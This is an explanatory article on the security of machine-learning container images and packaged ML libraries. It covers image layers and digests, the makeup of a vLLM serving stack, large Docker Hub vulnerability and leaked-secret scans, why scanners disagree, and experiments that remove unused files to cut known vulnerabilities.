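# Security of Container Base Images and Packaged Machine Learning Libraries

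## What a machine learning container image contains and how it can be compromised

A container image is a read-only package of files and settings from which a computer starts a program. The running copy, called a container, is a process that the operating system isolates from others on the machine, with its own view of the disk. Machine learning teams ship much of their software as images because a program that works on one computer often fails on another that lacks the right version of Python or of a library for the graphics processor (GPU). An image includes the versions the program needs. Most of its files come from people the user has never dealt with, and any mistakes or sabotage in their work become part of the image.

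### Layers, tags and digests

Developers usually write the recipe for an image in a text file called a Dockerfile, named after Docker, the company whose tools made containers popular. A FROM line names the base image, an existing image whose contents the new one inherits. Other lines run commands or copy in files, and each line that changes files adds a layer, which records those changes. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* uses a Python application as its example. The bottom layer holds basic commands and a package manager, and the next adds Python and its installer, pip. The layers above hold, in order, a list of the libraries the application needs, the libraries themselves, and the application's own code. Any image can serve as a base, so images can easily form long chains in which each builds on the one before.

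To start a container, Docker combines the image's layers into a single view of the disk and puts an empty, writable directory on top. The layers underneath never change, so a second application built on the same Python base shares that base's layers, including any flaws. A later layer can hide a file but cannot remove it from the layer below, so anyone who has the image can still extract a password file that a developer added and later deleted. Docker's *Building best practices* shows that a value stored in the environment by one line of a Dockerfile also persists after a later line tries to unset it.

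Registries are servers that store and distribute images. Docker Hub is the default, and NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs used for machine learning, runs its own, NGC. Users normally request an image by name and tag, a human-readable label such as "latest" that the publisher can move to a different image. In Docker's own example, the tag "3.21" for Alpine, a small Linux distribution, might point to version 3.21.1 today and 3.21.4 in three months. This is how people who rebuild get security patches. But it is only a convention, and no registry rule limits the replacement to a patch, so someone who steals the publisher's account can also move the tag.

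A digest is a cryptographic hash that identifies one exact image. The image's manifest, a small index file, lists the hash of every layer, and the digest is the hash of that manifest, so changing any byte in any layer changes the digest. A build that requests its base by digest gets exactly that image or nothing. However, Docker's *Image digests* explains that a single tag can cover several images, one per processor type, each with its own digest. Inspecting the Intel version of an image therefore does not check the ARM version under the same tag.

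Docker recommends pinning images by digest for full supply chain integrity, but warns that doing so opts out of automatic security fixes. The digest guarantees that the image stays the same, including any flaws it has.

### One serving image from the bottom up

vLLM is an open-source program that loads a language model and answers requests to it over a network. Its developers publish a ready-made image on Docker Hub. The table takes a stack of this kind apart, starting at the bottom.

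| Part | Purpose | Usual way in | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu or Debian | Operating system files | The FROM line, then apt for extra packages | Canonical or the Debian project |
| CUDA and cuDNN | Computation on NVIDIA GPUs; cuDNN supplies neural network routines | NVIDIA's base image, or pip together with PyTorch | NVIDIA |
| Python | Runs the code above it | apt or conda | The distribution's packagers, or the conda-forge community |
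| PyTorch | Builds, trains and runs neural networks | pip, formerly conda | The PyTorch project |
| Transformers | Model definitions and loading code | pip | Hugging Face |
| vLLM | Serves the model | pip | The vLLM project |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training | Download when the container starts | Whoever uploaded the model |

The three package managers install from different sources. apt installs the distribution's own packages, pip installs Python packages (by default from the public index PyPI), and conda can install Python itself along with compiled libraries in other languages. A single image often needs all three. PyTorch's own build file, in the copy hosted on Android's source server, is an example. apt first fetches system libraries for an Ubuntu 22.04 base. The build then downloads the latest conda installer from GitHub and runs it without checking it against a known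 hash. conda installs Python, and pip installs PyTorch from the project's own download site. The last stage starts again from a clean Ubuntu image and copies in only the finished conda directory, so the final image omits most of the compilers and build tools.

An archived version of Debian's *Dockerfile*, from the time of CUDA 11.3, used conda to install PyTorch and the CUDA toolkit together on ordinary PC processors. Debian's later *Dockerfile* uses pip instead, and a build meant for CUDA stops if the installed PyTorch lacks CUDA support.

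pip receives PyTorch as a wheel, the ready-built file format for Python packages, often with compiled libraries inside. A wheel's file name states what it fits. In the one that vLLM's installation guide fetches, "cu130" stands for CUDA 13.0, "cp38-abi3" for Python 3.8 or later, and "manylinux_2_35_x86_64" for a sufficiently recent Linux on a PC processor. That file comes from GitHub, while the same command adds PyTorch's package index as a further source for the libraries that vLLM needs.

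NVIDIA also publishes a PyTorch image, which it builds on its Ubuntu-based CUDA image and uses as the base for more specialised images. According to NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.06*, last updated in July 2026, the PyTorch image contains CUDA 13.3.0 and a pre-release build of PyTorch 2.13 that NVIDIA compiled, along with the complete PyTorch source code. Two images labelled PyTorch can therefore contain different builds from different organisations.

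The weights are loaded last and are usually stored outside the image. The standard command in vLLM's *Using Docker* uses the image tagged "latest" and names a model, Qwen3-0.6B, which vLLM downloads from Hugging Face's public model site if the machine has no copy. Pinning the image's digest does not pin that download, so the operator has to fix the model's revision separately. For users who need a very new model, the guide gives a two-line recipe that starts from "latest" and installs the development version of Transformers from its source repository. Both references can change, so the same recipe can produce a different image every day.

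Developers were assembling images from similar parts before vLLM existed. In *Studying the Practices of Deploying Machine Learning Projects on Docker*, Openja, Majidi and colleagues (2022) started with 30,139 machine learning repositories on GitHub, of which 3,075 contained a Dockerfile. They kept projects with at least 100 commits, a release and some sign of outside interest, and ended with 406 whose images they could find on Docker Hub. Applications made up 42% of these, tools for running and monitoring models 23%, and repositories that mainly host a model 3%. Ubuntu was the most common base image, followed by CUDA and Python images, and some projects started from ready-made images for PyTorch or its Google counterpart, TensorFlow. Depending on the type of project, the median image had 12 to 20 layers and about 50,000 to 90,000 files, too many for anyone to read before running them.

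Openja and colleagues did not look for vulnerabilities, and their sample favours mature, public projects from before the spread of large language models, so their study is best read as history. They cite an earlier study of 70,000 Dockerfiles of all kinds, in which Cito and colleagues found that missing version pins were the largest source of quality problems, at 28.6%, and that 34% of the Dockerfiles in a sample of 560 projects no longer built.

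### How machine learning images differ from others

Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable*, found that popular machine learning images were at least ten times as large as popular general ones. One TensorFlow image in their study had 39 layers. Some of the bulk is convenience software. For example, NVIDIA's *PyTorch Release 26.04* lists JupyterLab, a web notebook for writing and running code, which is useful to researchers but not to a server that only answers requests.

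Much of the GPU software is closed source. NVIDIA distributes cuDNN and cuBLAS, its library for matrix arithmetic, as compiled files without source code. Outsiders can test or disassemble these libraries, but they cannot rebuild them from source and compare the result with NVIDIA's files. Only NVIDIA can issue fixes for flaws in them.

Python packages for machine learning also contain much compiled C++ code. A wheel's metadata lists the Python packages it requires, but may omit compiled C++ libraries that its builder copied into it. Tools that rely on the metadata miss these omitted libraries, which are called phantom dependencies.

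Unlike most data files, a downloaded model can execute code, even in an image whose packages are all sound. Many older PyTorch models use pickle, Python's format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it without restrictions. The newer safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and descriptive text. Some models also come with their own Python files, which Transformers runs if the user agrees to trust them.

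The harm a compromised image can do also depends on what its container can access. vLLM's standard command gives the container every GPU on the machine, a Hugging Face access token, the host's shared memory and a writable folder of downloaded models. The NVIDIA version runs as root, the administrator account, unless the operator chooses otherwise. For AMD GPUs, the documented command turns off Docker's filter on system calls. For Intel GPUs, it starts the container in privileged mode, which removes most of the isolation. Malicious code in such a container could mine cryptocurrency on expensive hardware, copy the token, or alter cached models that other containers load later. Many deployments also add cloud storage credentials so that the program can read training data.

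### Inherited flaws, tampering and unknown contents

An image can endanger its user in three ways, and researchers study each with different evidence.

A container image can inherit known vulnerabilities from the layers it is built on. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered public record of a known software vulnerability that identifies the affected product and usually the affected versions. A flaw that nobody has reported has no CVE. Scanners list the packages in an image and match them to these records. Most scanners compare names and versions without examining how the program uses the code, so a match shows that a vulnerable version is present but not whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable code.

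Security fixes spread slowly because images inherit software from the images beneath them. If Ubuntu's maintainers fix a flaw in a system library, the fix reaches people who build on NVIDIA's images only after NVIDIA rebuilds those images, the users rebuild their own, and someone restarts the containers. NVIDIA describes its PyTorch image as a monthly release, but *PyTorch Release Notes* lists no release for July 2025. Users can install the patch in a layer of their own, but even a rebuild may not fetch it. Docker reuses a stored layer when the instruction that created it has not changed, so an old "install updates" line can leave old packages in place. A fully fresh build needs one option to fetch the current base image and another to ignore stored layers.

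NVIDIA's image also contains a file that locks each Python package to a specific version, and users must edit this file before they can replace a package. This affects fixes for ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. For example, the April 2026 image shipped with a version of NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library that gave wrong results in one kind of low-precision training, and NVIDIA told users to upgrade the library themselves.

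An attacker may put malicious content in an image by taking over a publisher's account, breaking into the system that builds a package, or uploading a package under a name that victims are likely to install. PyTorch's build file is vulnerable to the last method. On ARM processors, it makes pip use PyTorch's package index alongside PyPI instead of replacing PyPI. An attacker could therefore register on PyPI a name that the project uses only on its own index, and pip might install the attacker's package. A scanner that matches versions to CVEs is nearly useless against a new attack because no record exists until someone discovers the attack.

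Provenance addresses part of this problem. It is a verifiable record of who built an artifact, from what source and by what process. A signed record lets a user check that an image came from the project's own build system, but it does not prove that the source code was harmless.

The remedies for flaws and for tampering conflict. Rebuilding often from moving tags brings in fixes quickly, but it can bring in a poisoned release just as fast. Pinning everything by digest prevents later tampering from reaching the image, but also leaves old flaws in place. A team can pin digests and still update them on a schedule, but someone has to check each new version first.

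Zhang and colleagues observe that many users treat machine learning containers as black boxes. Users who don't know what an image contains cannot tell whether a newly announced flaw affects them. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to solve this problem. It is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, normally with their versions. The publisher can produce it during the build, or a tool can reconstruct it from the finished image, but a reconstructed list omits any components the tool fails to recognise.

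Lists written for human readers are a poor substitute, even when they come from the publisher. For February 2026, NVIDIA's *CUDA DL Release 26.02* gives a parts list for the CUDA image, though NVIDIA marks the list as incomplete. It includes version 56.0 of the networking library rdma-core and version 2.16.2 of the charting tool TensorBoard. NVIDIA's *PyG Release 26.02*, which covers an image for graph data two steps further up the chain, lists older versions of both, rdma-core 50.0 and TensorBoard 2.9.0. It also lists the data-processing suite RAPIDS as part of the underlying PyTorch image, although NVIDIA says it removed RAPIDS from that image in September 2025. The PyG list may be out of date, or a later build step may have replaced newer libraries with older ones. A user would have to open the image to find out.

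## What large scans of public images have found

Most large studies of container images examine Docker Hub, because anyone can download from it and many other images are built from the ones it hosts. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026), from the Federal University of Pampa in Brazil, is the largest study to use several scanners. It presents ChimangoScan, a system that lists Docker Hub's repositories (named collections of images, such as "python", that usually hold many tags), works out which images build on which, and runs six open-source scanners on the images that others depend on most.

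### Ranking images by what inherits from them

Docker Hub's search returns at most 10,000 results per query, so the crawler searched for names starting with each letter, digit and symbol, and lengthened any prefix that hit the limit. About two million queries found 12,716,568 repositories with 663.8 billion recorded downloads, or "pulls". Only 113 repositories account for 60.6% of all pulls, while the median repository has 62 pulls.

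ChimangoScan then reconstructed the family tree of the images. It gives each layer an identifier by hashing the layer's digest together with the identifier of the layer beneath it. Two layers with the same content but different histories therefore get different identifiers, and no layer has more than one parent, so the layers form a collection of trees. The team started with the most-pulled repositories and had processed 5.6 million repositories, or 44%, when it froze the data.

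Each image I then receives an exposure score:

E(I) = p(R_I) + Σ p(R_D), summed over every descendant D that I owns.

Here R_I is the repository that publishes image I, R_D is the one that publishes D, and p is a repository's pull count. The owner of D is the image with the most pulls among D and its ancestors. Suppose someone builds a Python image on Alpine, and someone else builds an application on the Python image. If Alpine has the most pulls of the three, it gets credit for all of them, and the Python image gets credit only for its own. This rule avoids counting the same download for several bases.

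Alpine has 11.8 billion pulls of its own, and images other people have built on it add roughly 71 billion. Its exposure is therefore about 83 billion pulls, the highest on Docker Hub, and about 86% of that comes from those other images. The web server nginx is also very popular, but few people build on it, so nearly all its exposure comes from its own pulls.

The score works better for ranking images than for counting people at risk, because an automated build system may fetch the same image many times a day. Docker Hub also counts pulls per repository, not per image, so the formula as written can credit Alpine with all of a repository's pulls even if only some of the repository's tags build on Alpine.

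Kapelinski and colleagues scanned the 52,895 images with the highest scores. They used the "latest" tag of each repository, in the version built for ordinary PC processors. These repositories account for 84.7% of all recorded pulls. Syft listed the software in each image, and Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner matched packages to known vulnerabilities. Dockle checked the configuration, and TruffleHog searched for passwords and keys.

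### Nearly every image has known flaws

At least one scanner found a known vulnerability in 96.3% of the images, and a critical one in 93.4%. The median image had 885 findings, but that total combines the output of three tools, so a CVE that all three report counts three times. In a companion study, *A Uniform Random-Sample Security Measurement of Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski and Kreutz ran the same six scanners on 2,879 images drawn at random from the same crawl. The median was 947 findings per image before they removed duplicates and 260 distinct CVEs after. The typical high-exposure image probably also has a few hundred distinct CVEs.

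The 93.4% figure also depends on how the tools grade severity, since an image counts if any of the three rates any finding critical. OSV-Scanner rated 9.8% of its findings critical and Trivy only 3.3%. A different tool and sample can give a much lower rate. Davison (2026), in *Two-thirds of Docker Hub images contain critical vulnerabilities*, reports that the security company Kaspersky scanned 100 randomly chosen images with its own product and found critical vulnerabilities in 64. Even with only 100 images, the gap between 64% and 93.4% is too wide to be chance.

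Docker curates a small set of "official" images. The 130 official images in the ChimangoScan sample had a median of 455 findings, against 886 for the 52,765 that other people and companies publish. But the official images were almost as likely to have at least one flaw rated high or critical: 93.8% did, compared with 95.6% of the others.

The number of distinct vulnerabilities in an image was almost unrelated to its popularity or exposure. The rank correlation was −0.01 with pulls and −0.02 with exposure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Every image in this sample ranks near the top, which could hide a difference between popular and obscure images. The random sample suggests that any such difference is small, since 94.4% of its images had a critical vulnerability, only one percentage point more than in the high-exposure group. However, Kapelinski and Kreutz could scan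 only 60% of the repositories they drew for the random sample, mainly because many had no "latest" tag. Those repositories tend to be dormant, and their images may be more vulnerable.

Age is a better guide to how many vulnerabilities an image has. In the ChimangoScan sample, images updated by their publishers within the past year had a median of 414 vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for those updated less recently. Kapelinski and Kreutz also found more vulnerabilities in older base images when they ran 14 scanners on 5,606 images from 20 Linux distributions for *A Multi-Scanner Census of the Linux Operating-System Base Images of Docker Hub*, published in September 2026. The average rose from 289 findings in images less than six months old to 1,118 in images more than four years old. In a regression with age and the number of packages on the same scale, age had a coefficient of 0.44 and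 the number of packages had one of 0.15. Among Ubuntu images, though, the number of packages mattered more than age.

The same census found large differences between distributions. Debian images averaged about 329 findings rated high or critical. Ubuntu images, which Openja and colleagues found to be the most common base for machine learning projects, averaged 79. Fedora, Arch and several others had few or none. These low counts don't show that the images are free of flaws, because scanners detect only the flaws listed in their databases, and some distributions publish much more thorough security notices than others. Kapelinski and Kreutz attribute the differences more to notices and patching speed than to image size.

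Old base images also stay in use. The CentOS maintainers ended support for all official images in June 2024, yet the CentOS repository has 1.2 billion pulls and ranks fifth among the bases in the census.

### How one flaw reaches a million images

The layer trees can be used to estimate how far a single flaw spreads. Nearly every Linux image includes zlib, a small compression library. One zlib flaw, CVE-2026-27171, appeared in 23,726 of the scanned images (44.9%). Those images account for 47.3% of the sample's total exposure, so the flaw is slightly more common in images that others depend on.

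Kapelinski and colleagues then took the 23,013 affected images that they could place in the layer trees and collected every image descended from at least one of them. They found 1,129,391 distinct descendants, about 49 for each starting image. Three flaws in libcrypto3, a package of cryptographic routines, reached slightly more images.

They describe these totals as lower bounds, because the trees cover only 44% of repositories. This is correct for the number of images that contain an affected layer, but less certain for the number that still run the flawed code. The team did not scan most of the million descendants, and some developers who build on an old base may have installed a newer zlib on top of it. The number who did is unknown, so the number of images that still run the flawed code could be higher or lower than 1.13 million.

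### Why the scanners disagree

The three vulnerability scanners that Kapelinski and colleagues used largely disagreed. After merging findings that named the same vulnerability and package in the same image, the researchers had 80.7 million distinct findings. Of these, 66.8% came from only one scanner and 2.7% came from all three. The best single scanner found 66.9% of the total. The researchers conclude that a team with one scanner misses about one vulnerability in three.

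The published totals show that much of the disagreement comes from OSV-Scanner. Grype and Trivy had 22.2 million findings in common. By subtraction, OSV-Scanner had at most about 7 million findings that Grype or Trivy also reported, although its raw output was 38 million. The 2.7% therefore mostly reflects how seldom OSV-Scanner's results match the others, which could have several causes besides missed flaws.

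Failed scans explain only a little of the disagreement between the scanners. Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images, usually because parallel copies of the program were competing for the same cache, so the three scanners could not agree on those images. If the failed images resemble the others, leaving them out would raise the 2.7% agreement rate to about 3.4%. The rate would stay below 4% even if the other two scanners' failures were also left out.

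Scanners may report the same flaw under different names. Linux distributions often repair a flaw in an older version of a program without moving to the newest one, so they keep their own records of which packages are affected. *Supporting the upstream field in OSV* (Lowe and Gong, 2025) explains that OSV-Scanner's report now shows the distribution's own notice, such as a Debian Security Advisory, and hides the CVEs that the notice covers. Two months later, *Decoupling Alpine and Debian CVE trackers from main OSV CVE record* (Lowe, 2025) announced that Debian's individual records in Google's OSV database would also get new names, of the form DEBIAN-CVE-20XX-XXXX. Trivy or Grype may report the same flaw under its plain CVE number.

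Merging records by alias can still count the same flaw twice. In a sample record for a PHP flaw, Ubuntu leaves the "aliases" field empty and puts the original CVE number in a separate field called "upstream", so a program that checks only aliases would treat the two names as separate flaws. Kapelinski and colleagues say they grouped findings by vulnerability and package, but they do not describe translating between names. If they used the scanners' names unchanged, some of the disagreement between scanners comes from naming differences.

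Packages also have several names. Debian builds more than one installable package from the same source code, and the installed copy of zlib is called zlib1g. The sample output in Google's *Container Image Scanning*, the documentation for OSV-Scanner, lists a Debian package as "zlib". A strict comparison of two scanners' results would treat "zlib" and "zlib1g" as different packages even if both scanners had found the same CVE in the same file. In their census of base images, Kapelinski and Kreutz noticed this problem with another scanner, Clair, and left package names out of their comparison.

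They did the same in the random sample, where they compared only the image and the CVE. All three scanners then agreed on 11.1% of findings, compared with 2.7% in the main study. Trivy failed on a third of those images, and a rough correction for that would raise the figure to about 17%. Agreement among all three scanners is therefore low by either method, but 2.7% is probably too low. The share of findings that only one scanner reported was similar in both, at 70.5% in the random sample and 66.8% in the main study. This result is more reliable, although differences in the names of vulnerabilities could inflate it as well.

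The scanners still disagree after allowing for differences in naming. In the census, Grype reported 636,000 pairs of image and CVE, and Trivy reported 323,000. Their overlap score was 0.36, where 1 means identical results. Grype therefore found nearly four-fifths of what Trivy found, and most of the disagreement consists of extra findings from Grype. OSV-Scanner contributed only 16,000 pairs, all for programming-language packages, even though it can also scan Debian's own packages. Its Debian results may be missing because their names do not begin with "CVE" or because of a scanner setting.

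The tools also use different databases and rules. Docker's *Advisory database sources and matching service* attributes differences in results across the industry to the variety of sources and methods. Google's sample output omits flaws that Debian considers unimportant, including eight in a single package that another tool might list.

None of these comparisons shows which scanner is right. A finding that only Grype reports could be a flaw the others missed or a false alarm, and nobody checked the 80.7 million findings by hand. The claim that one scanner misses a third of vulnerabilities holds only if every finding is real and no flaw appears under two names. Measuring accuracy requires images whose contents are known in advance. Because the scanners disagree, a vulnerability count means little without the name of the scanner. Anyone who tracks an image over time should use the same scanner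 throughout, since switching can change the count even if the image is no more or less secure.

### Settings that describe the scanner's own machine

Dockle found at least one configuration problem in 98.0% of the images. The most common problem, also found in 98.0% of them, was that Docker Content Trust was off. When turned on, this older feature makes Docker refuse images whose tags have no valid signature.

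According to Mirantis' *Client Enforcement with Docker Content Trust*, however, the setting belongs to the Docker program on the user's computer and is off by default. The scanner's documentation, goodwithtech's *Dockle*, recommends setting a variable on that computer before downloading or building an image. Changing the image itself would not help. The result therefore almost certainly describes the researchers' own machines, which would explain why Dockle gave the warning on practically all of the 98.0% of images it finished scanning. The result will soon be obsolete in any case, because Docker is retiring the feature and will shut down the signature service behind it on December 8, 2026.

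The other checks do concern the images. Of those scanned, 94.1% had no health check, a command that lets Docker detect when a program has stopped working properly, but this affects reliability more than security. More seriously, 79.1% set up no ordinary user and so run as root by default, and 9.2% had an account with an empty password. Dockle also reported a possible credential in a file or environment variable in 19.5% of the images, but its detection relies partly on suspicious names, and the team did not check these results by hand.

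### Passwords and keys left in images

Developers sometimes leave working passwords or access keys in the images they publish. TruffleHog, a tool that searches for text resembling these credentials, found matches in 76.9% of the high-exposure images. Kapelinski and colleagues classified a random sample of 1,100 of the 4.9 million matches by hand. Only three looked like working credentials: a key for an application's service account, a key that identifies a server, and an access token in a log file. The other 99.7% were false alarms, most of them checksums of software packages and other operating system data.

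The random sample gave almost the same result, with five plausible credentials among 1,100 hits. In the census of base images, none of 1,100 hits was a real credential. The scanner also raised malware warnings for 85% of the base images, but a separate check of 1,100 of these warnings found no real malware.

Leaks may still be significant. The sample contained three plausible credentials in 1,100 hits, or 0.27%, and the same rate across all 4.9 million hits would give about 13,000. The margin of error runs from roughly 5,000 to 40,000, and the number of distinct keys may be lower because related images may contain copies of the same key. The study's results table also lists 2,209 TruffleHog hits as critical, a grade the team says it reserved for secrets verified as live. The team does not discuss these hits, and leaves testing the plausible credentials in its sample to future work.

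Studies that filter their hits get much lower rates. *Secrets Revealed in Container Images* (Dahlmanns et al., 2023) searched 337,171 images from Docker Hub and 8,076 private registries and found secrets in 8.5% of them, including 52,107 private keys and 3,158 keys for online services. The 8.5% figure is the most useful estimate of how many images leak secrets, and is about a ninth of the raw rate from TruffleHog.

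The number of exposed credentials falls further when researchers test which ones still work. *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (Pagani and Ivanov, 2026), from the security company Binarly, reports a scan of images from more than 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, including files that developers had deleted in later layers. The scan found 98,816 strings in the format of a known type of secret, but more than 50,000 of these came from seven files of application data. The researchers tested keys where the provider offered a safe way to do so, and confirmed 199 as valid. Of those, 54 were for OpenAI, 23 for Hugging Face and 4 for Anthropic, so AI services accounted for 41%.

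The count of 199 is a minimum because Binarly could not test every type of credential, and a key that had expired by the time of the scan may have worked when the image first appeared. Pagani and Ivanov chose accounts where a leak would do the most damage, so their results are weak evidence about the average image.

Flare, a rival of Binarly, reported far more AI keys. Morag's (2025) report for Flare, *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, aimed to find leaked credentials and establish which were real. eSecurity Planet's *Flare Finds 10,000 Docker Hub Images Exposing Sensitive Secrets* puts the number of keys for AI models at nearly 4,000. Flare's results cannot be turned into a rate without the total number of images searched. Both companies sell security services, which gives them a reason to publicise large numbers, although Binarly's slides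 warn against doing so.

### Docker Hub scans since 2017

According to Kapelinski and colleagues, Shu, Gu and Enck published the first large scan in 2017 and showed that images inherit vulnerabilities from the images they are built on. In 2020, Liu and colleagues scanned a much larger collection and also looked for malicious images. *Vulnerability Analysis of 2500 Docker Hub Images*, by Wist, Helsem and Gligoroski (2020), compared Docker Hub's categories of images. In 2023, Mills, White and Legg used six scanners on a small sample. *Dr. Docker*, by Shi and colleagues (2025), selected images by their influence on other images, and ChimangoScan reuses some of its methods and code. The table gives the results of the studies by Shu, Liu, Mills and Shi as Kapelinski and colleagues report them.

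| Study | Images | Scanners | Main result on vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, 2017 | 356,218 | 1 | Over 80% of images affected; more than 180 vulnerabilities per image |
| Liu and colleagues, 2020 | 2.2 million, only some scanned for vulnerabilities | 1 | Serious flaws in about 30% of official and over 64% of community images; 42 malicious images |
| *Vulnerability Analysis of 2500 Docker Hub Images* | 2,500 | 1 | 17.8% of images had no known flaw |
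| Mills and colleagues, 2023 | 380 | 6 | 98.4% of images affected |
| *Dr. Docker*, 2025 | 33,952, of which 3,000 scanned for vulnerabilities | 1 | 93.7% of images affected |
| Kapelinski and colleagues | 52,895 | 6 | 96.3% of images affected |

The rates seem to rise, but some studies counted any vulnerability and others only serious ones, and each sampled Docker Hub in its own way. Using more scanners also finds more vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues found serious flaws in about 30% of official images, while ChimangoScan found them in 93.8%. Part of this increase could come from the tools, and part from the growing number of vulnerability records, with 48,185 new CVEs added in 2025. Even an unchanged image matches more records every year as researchers report old flaws in its software.

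The ranking of publishers has also varied. Wist and colleagues found that "certified" images, which come from approved commercial publishers, were the worst category by median. Of these, 82% had at least one serious flaw, compared with 45.9% of official images, so well-known publishers evidently did not always keep their images up to date.

Studies using different methods support the conclusion that known vulnerabilities have been common on Docker Hub for nine years. The agreement among the three 2026 studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because they come from the same laboratory and use the same scanning system, so an error in that system would affect all three.

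### From a match to an actual risk

A version match does not show that an attacker could exploit the flaw. For example, the PHP flaw in Ubuntu's sample record can crash a server only when the SOAP extension, which handles a particular kind of web request, parses XML with a name prefix of more than two gigabytes. A scanner that compares versions will flag every image with an affected copy of PHP, including those that never receive such requests. A critical flaw adds one to the count whether it is in an internet-facing program or an unused tool.

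The ChimangoScan sample is not specific to machine learning either. It covers only Docker Hub, not NVIDIA's NGC. Kapelinski and colleagues give no separate results for images with PyTorch, TensorFlow or Hugging Face software, but others could extract those results from the data they have released.

Some of these findings should still apply to machine learning images. Operating system packages account for 76.9% of the high and critical findings in the sample, and a PyTorch image built on Ubuntu inherits those packages like any other image. Python packages account for only about 2%, but this is because the sample includes many web servers and databases. Evidence about the Python code and GPU libraries in the upper layers has to come from machine learning images themselves, such as those Zhang and colleagues examined in 2022.

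## Experiments that remove unused files from machine learning images

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, measured how much of a machine learning image a typical job needs. They took images containing TensorFlow or PyTorch, deleted every file that a particular job never opened, and counted the remaining known vulnerabilities. They first posted the work in 2022 and published the final version in 2024. The images date from 2020 to 2022, so the counts are out of date. But unlike an ordinary scan, the experiment shows how many of an image's known vulnerabilities are in files the job uses.

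### Deleting what a job never opens

The team tested 15 containers, each combining one of eight images with a training, serving or fine-tuning job. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Four containers shared a TensorFlow 2.4 image, three shared a PyTorch 1.12 image, four used images from NVIDIA's registry, and the other four used programs for serving models.

For each container, the researchers ran the job and logged its system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The tool Cimplifier then kept the files that appeared in the log and deleted the rest. The researchers had to modify Cimplifier because it missed some files that complex jobs used. They also tried a similar tool, DockerSlim, but it broke the containers by deleting GPU libraries that the jobs needed.

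The researchers then reran the jobs in the reduced containers and published before-and-after results for three of them. The language model BERT reached 84% accuracy in both versions, and fine-tuning it took 230 minutes in the reduced container and 232 in the original. An image classifier that trained for 13 days reached 66% accuracy in both. The reduced containers deployed faster because there was less to download. One NVIDIA container was ready in 59 seconds instead of 216.

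The team calls the share of a container that it could remove the "bloat degree":

d = (s − s′) / s

A container's bloat degree is (s − s′) / s, where s is its original size and s′ is its reduced size. The PyTorch container for fine-tuning BERT shrank from 8.52 GB to 1.74 GB, so its bloat degree is (8.52 − 1.74) / 8.52 = 0.80, meaning the job used only a fifth of the image. In 13 of the 15 containers, more than half of the image was unused. The table gives eight of the 15 results.

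| Image | Job | Size in GB, before and after | Bloat degree | CVEs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.12 | Fine-tuning BERT | 8.52 → 1.74 | 0.80 | 390 → 20 |
| PyTorch 1.12 | Training a Transformer (text) | 8.52 → 1.79 | 0.79 | 390 → 72 |
| PyTorch 1.12 | Training ResNet (images) | 8.52 → 1.79 | 0.79 | 390 → 28 |
| TensorFlow 2.4 | Fine-tuning BERT | 6.34 → 2.22 | 0.65 | 1,612 → 425 |
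| TensorFlow 2.4 | Training Mask R-CNN (images) | 6.34 → 4.04 | 0.36 | 1,612 → 425 |
| TensorFlow Serving 2.4 | Serving ResNet | 8.43 → 3.92 | 0.53 | 887 → 8 |
| NVIDIA's BERT image (PyTorch) | Fine-tuning BERT | 15.10 → 3.28 | 0.78 | 1,836 → 346 |
| NVIDIA's Mask R-CNN image (TensorFlow) | Training Mask R-CNN | 11.50 → 4.05 | 0.65 | 2,641 → 900 |

An image's bloat degree depends on the job it runs. In one TensorFlow image, 65% went unused when fine-tuning BERT and 36% when training Mask R-CNN, a model that outlines objects in pictures.

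Duplicate files may also explain part of the PyTorch results. The study's package list includes a copy of PyTorch installed by conda, about 2.6 GB in size, from which no job opened any files, and a copy installed by pip, of which the jobs used about 90%. Some containers therefore probably had PyTorch twice. The duplicate is still waste, but it is easier to fix than waste inside the library.

### Which vulnerabilities disappeared

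The researchers used Grype to list the CVEs in each original image. Trivy gave similar totals, but scanners can report similar totals while finding different CVEs. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) measured an overlap of only 69.4% between Grype and Trivy.

Scanning the reduced containers would not have worked, because scanners identify packages from index files that record what is installed. Few jobs open those files, so Cimplifier can delete them, and a scanner would then miss the packages that remain and report no vulnerabilities in them. The team instead counted a CVE as removed if the files linked to it were gone. However, vulnerability records usually name a package and not a file, so the result depends on how accurately the team linked files to CVEs.

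By this count, 66% to 99% of the known vulnerabilities disappeared. The largest drop was in TensorFlow Serving, from 887 CVEs to 8. More than half of that drop has little to do with security, because 462 of the CVEs belonged to linux-libc-dev, a 5 MB package of header files that describe the Linux kernel's interface for compiling programs. Scanners match the kernel's flaws to this package, but a container runs on the host machine's kernel, so deleting the headers does not fix those flaws.

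Excluding the headers, TensorFlow Serving started with 425 CVEs, and removing unused files eliminated 417 of them (98%), so the headers do not explain the result. They still inflate the CVE totals, probably for every image in the table, because all 15 containers included the package and no job used it.

The number of CVEs left after unused files are removed can vary widely with the job. The three PyTorch containers in the table started from the same image with 390 CVEs, but 20 remained in the BERT container, 72 in the Transformer container and 28 in the ResNet container. The Transformer and ResNet containers were the same size after the reduction, so size is a poor guide to the number of flaws left. In contrast, the four jobs that used the TensorFlow 2.4 image each left 425 CVEs (the match with the TensorFlow Serving figure above is a coincidence), even though the reduced containers ranged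 from 2.21 to 4.04 GB. All four jobs presumably needed the same flawed packages, and TensorFlow itself is the most likely source of many of the remaining CVEs.

The reduction was smaller for more severe CVEs. Summing the published counts for all 15 containers, total CVEs fell by 76%, but high-severity CVEs fell by 43% and critical CVEs by only 21%, from 250 to 197. These sums count a shared image once for each job that uses it, but the pattern also appears within single images. In the TensorFlow 2.4 image, 12 of the 13 critical CVEs remained after every job.

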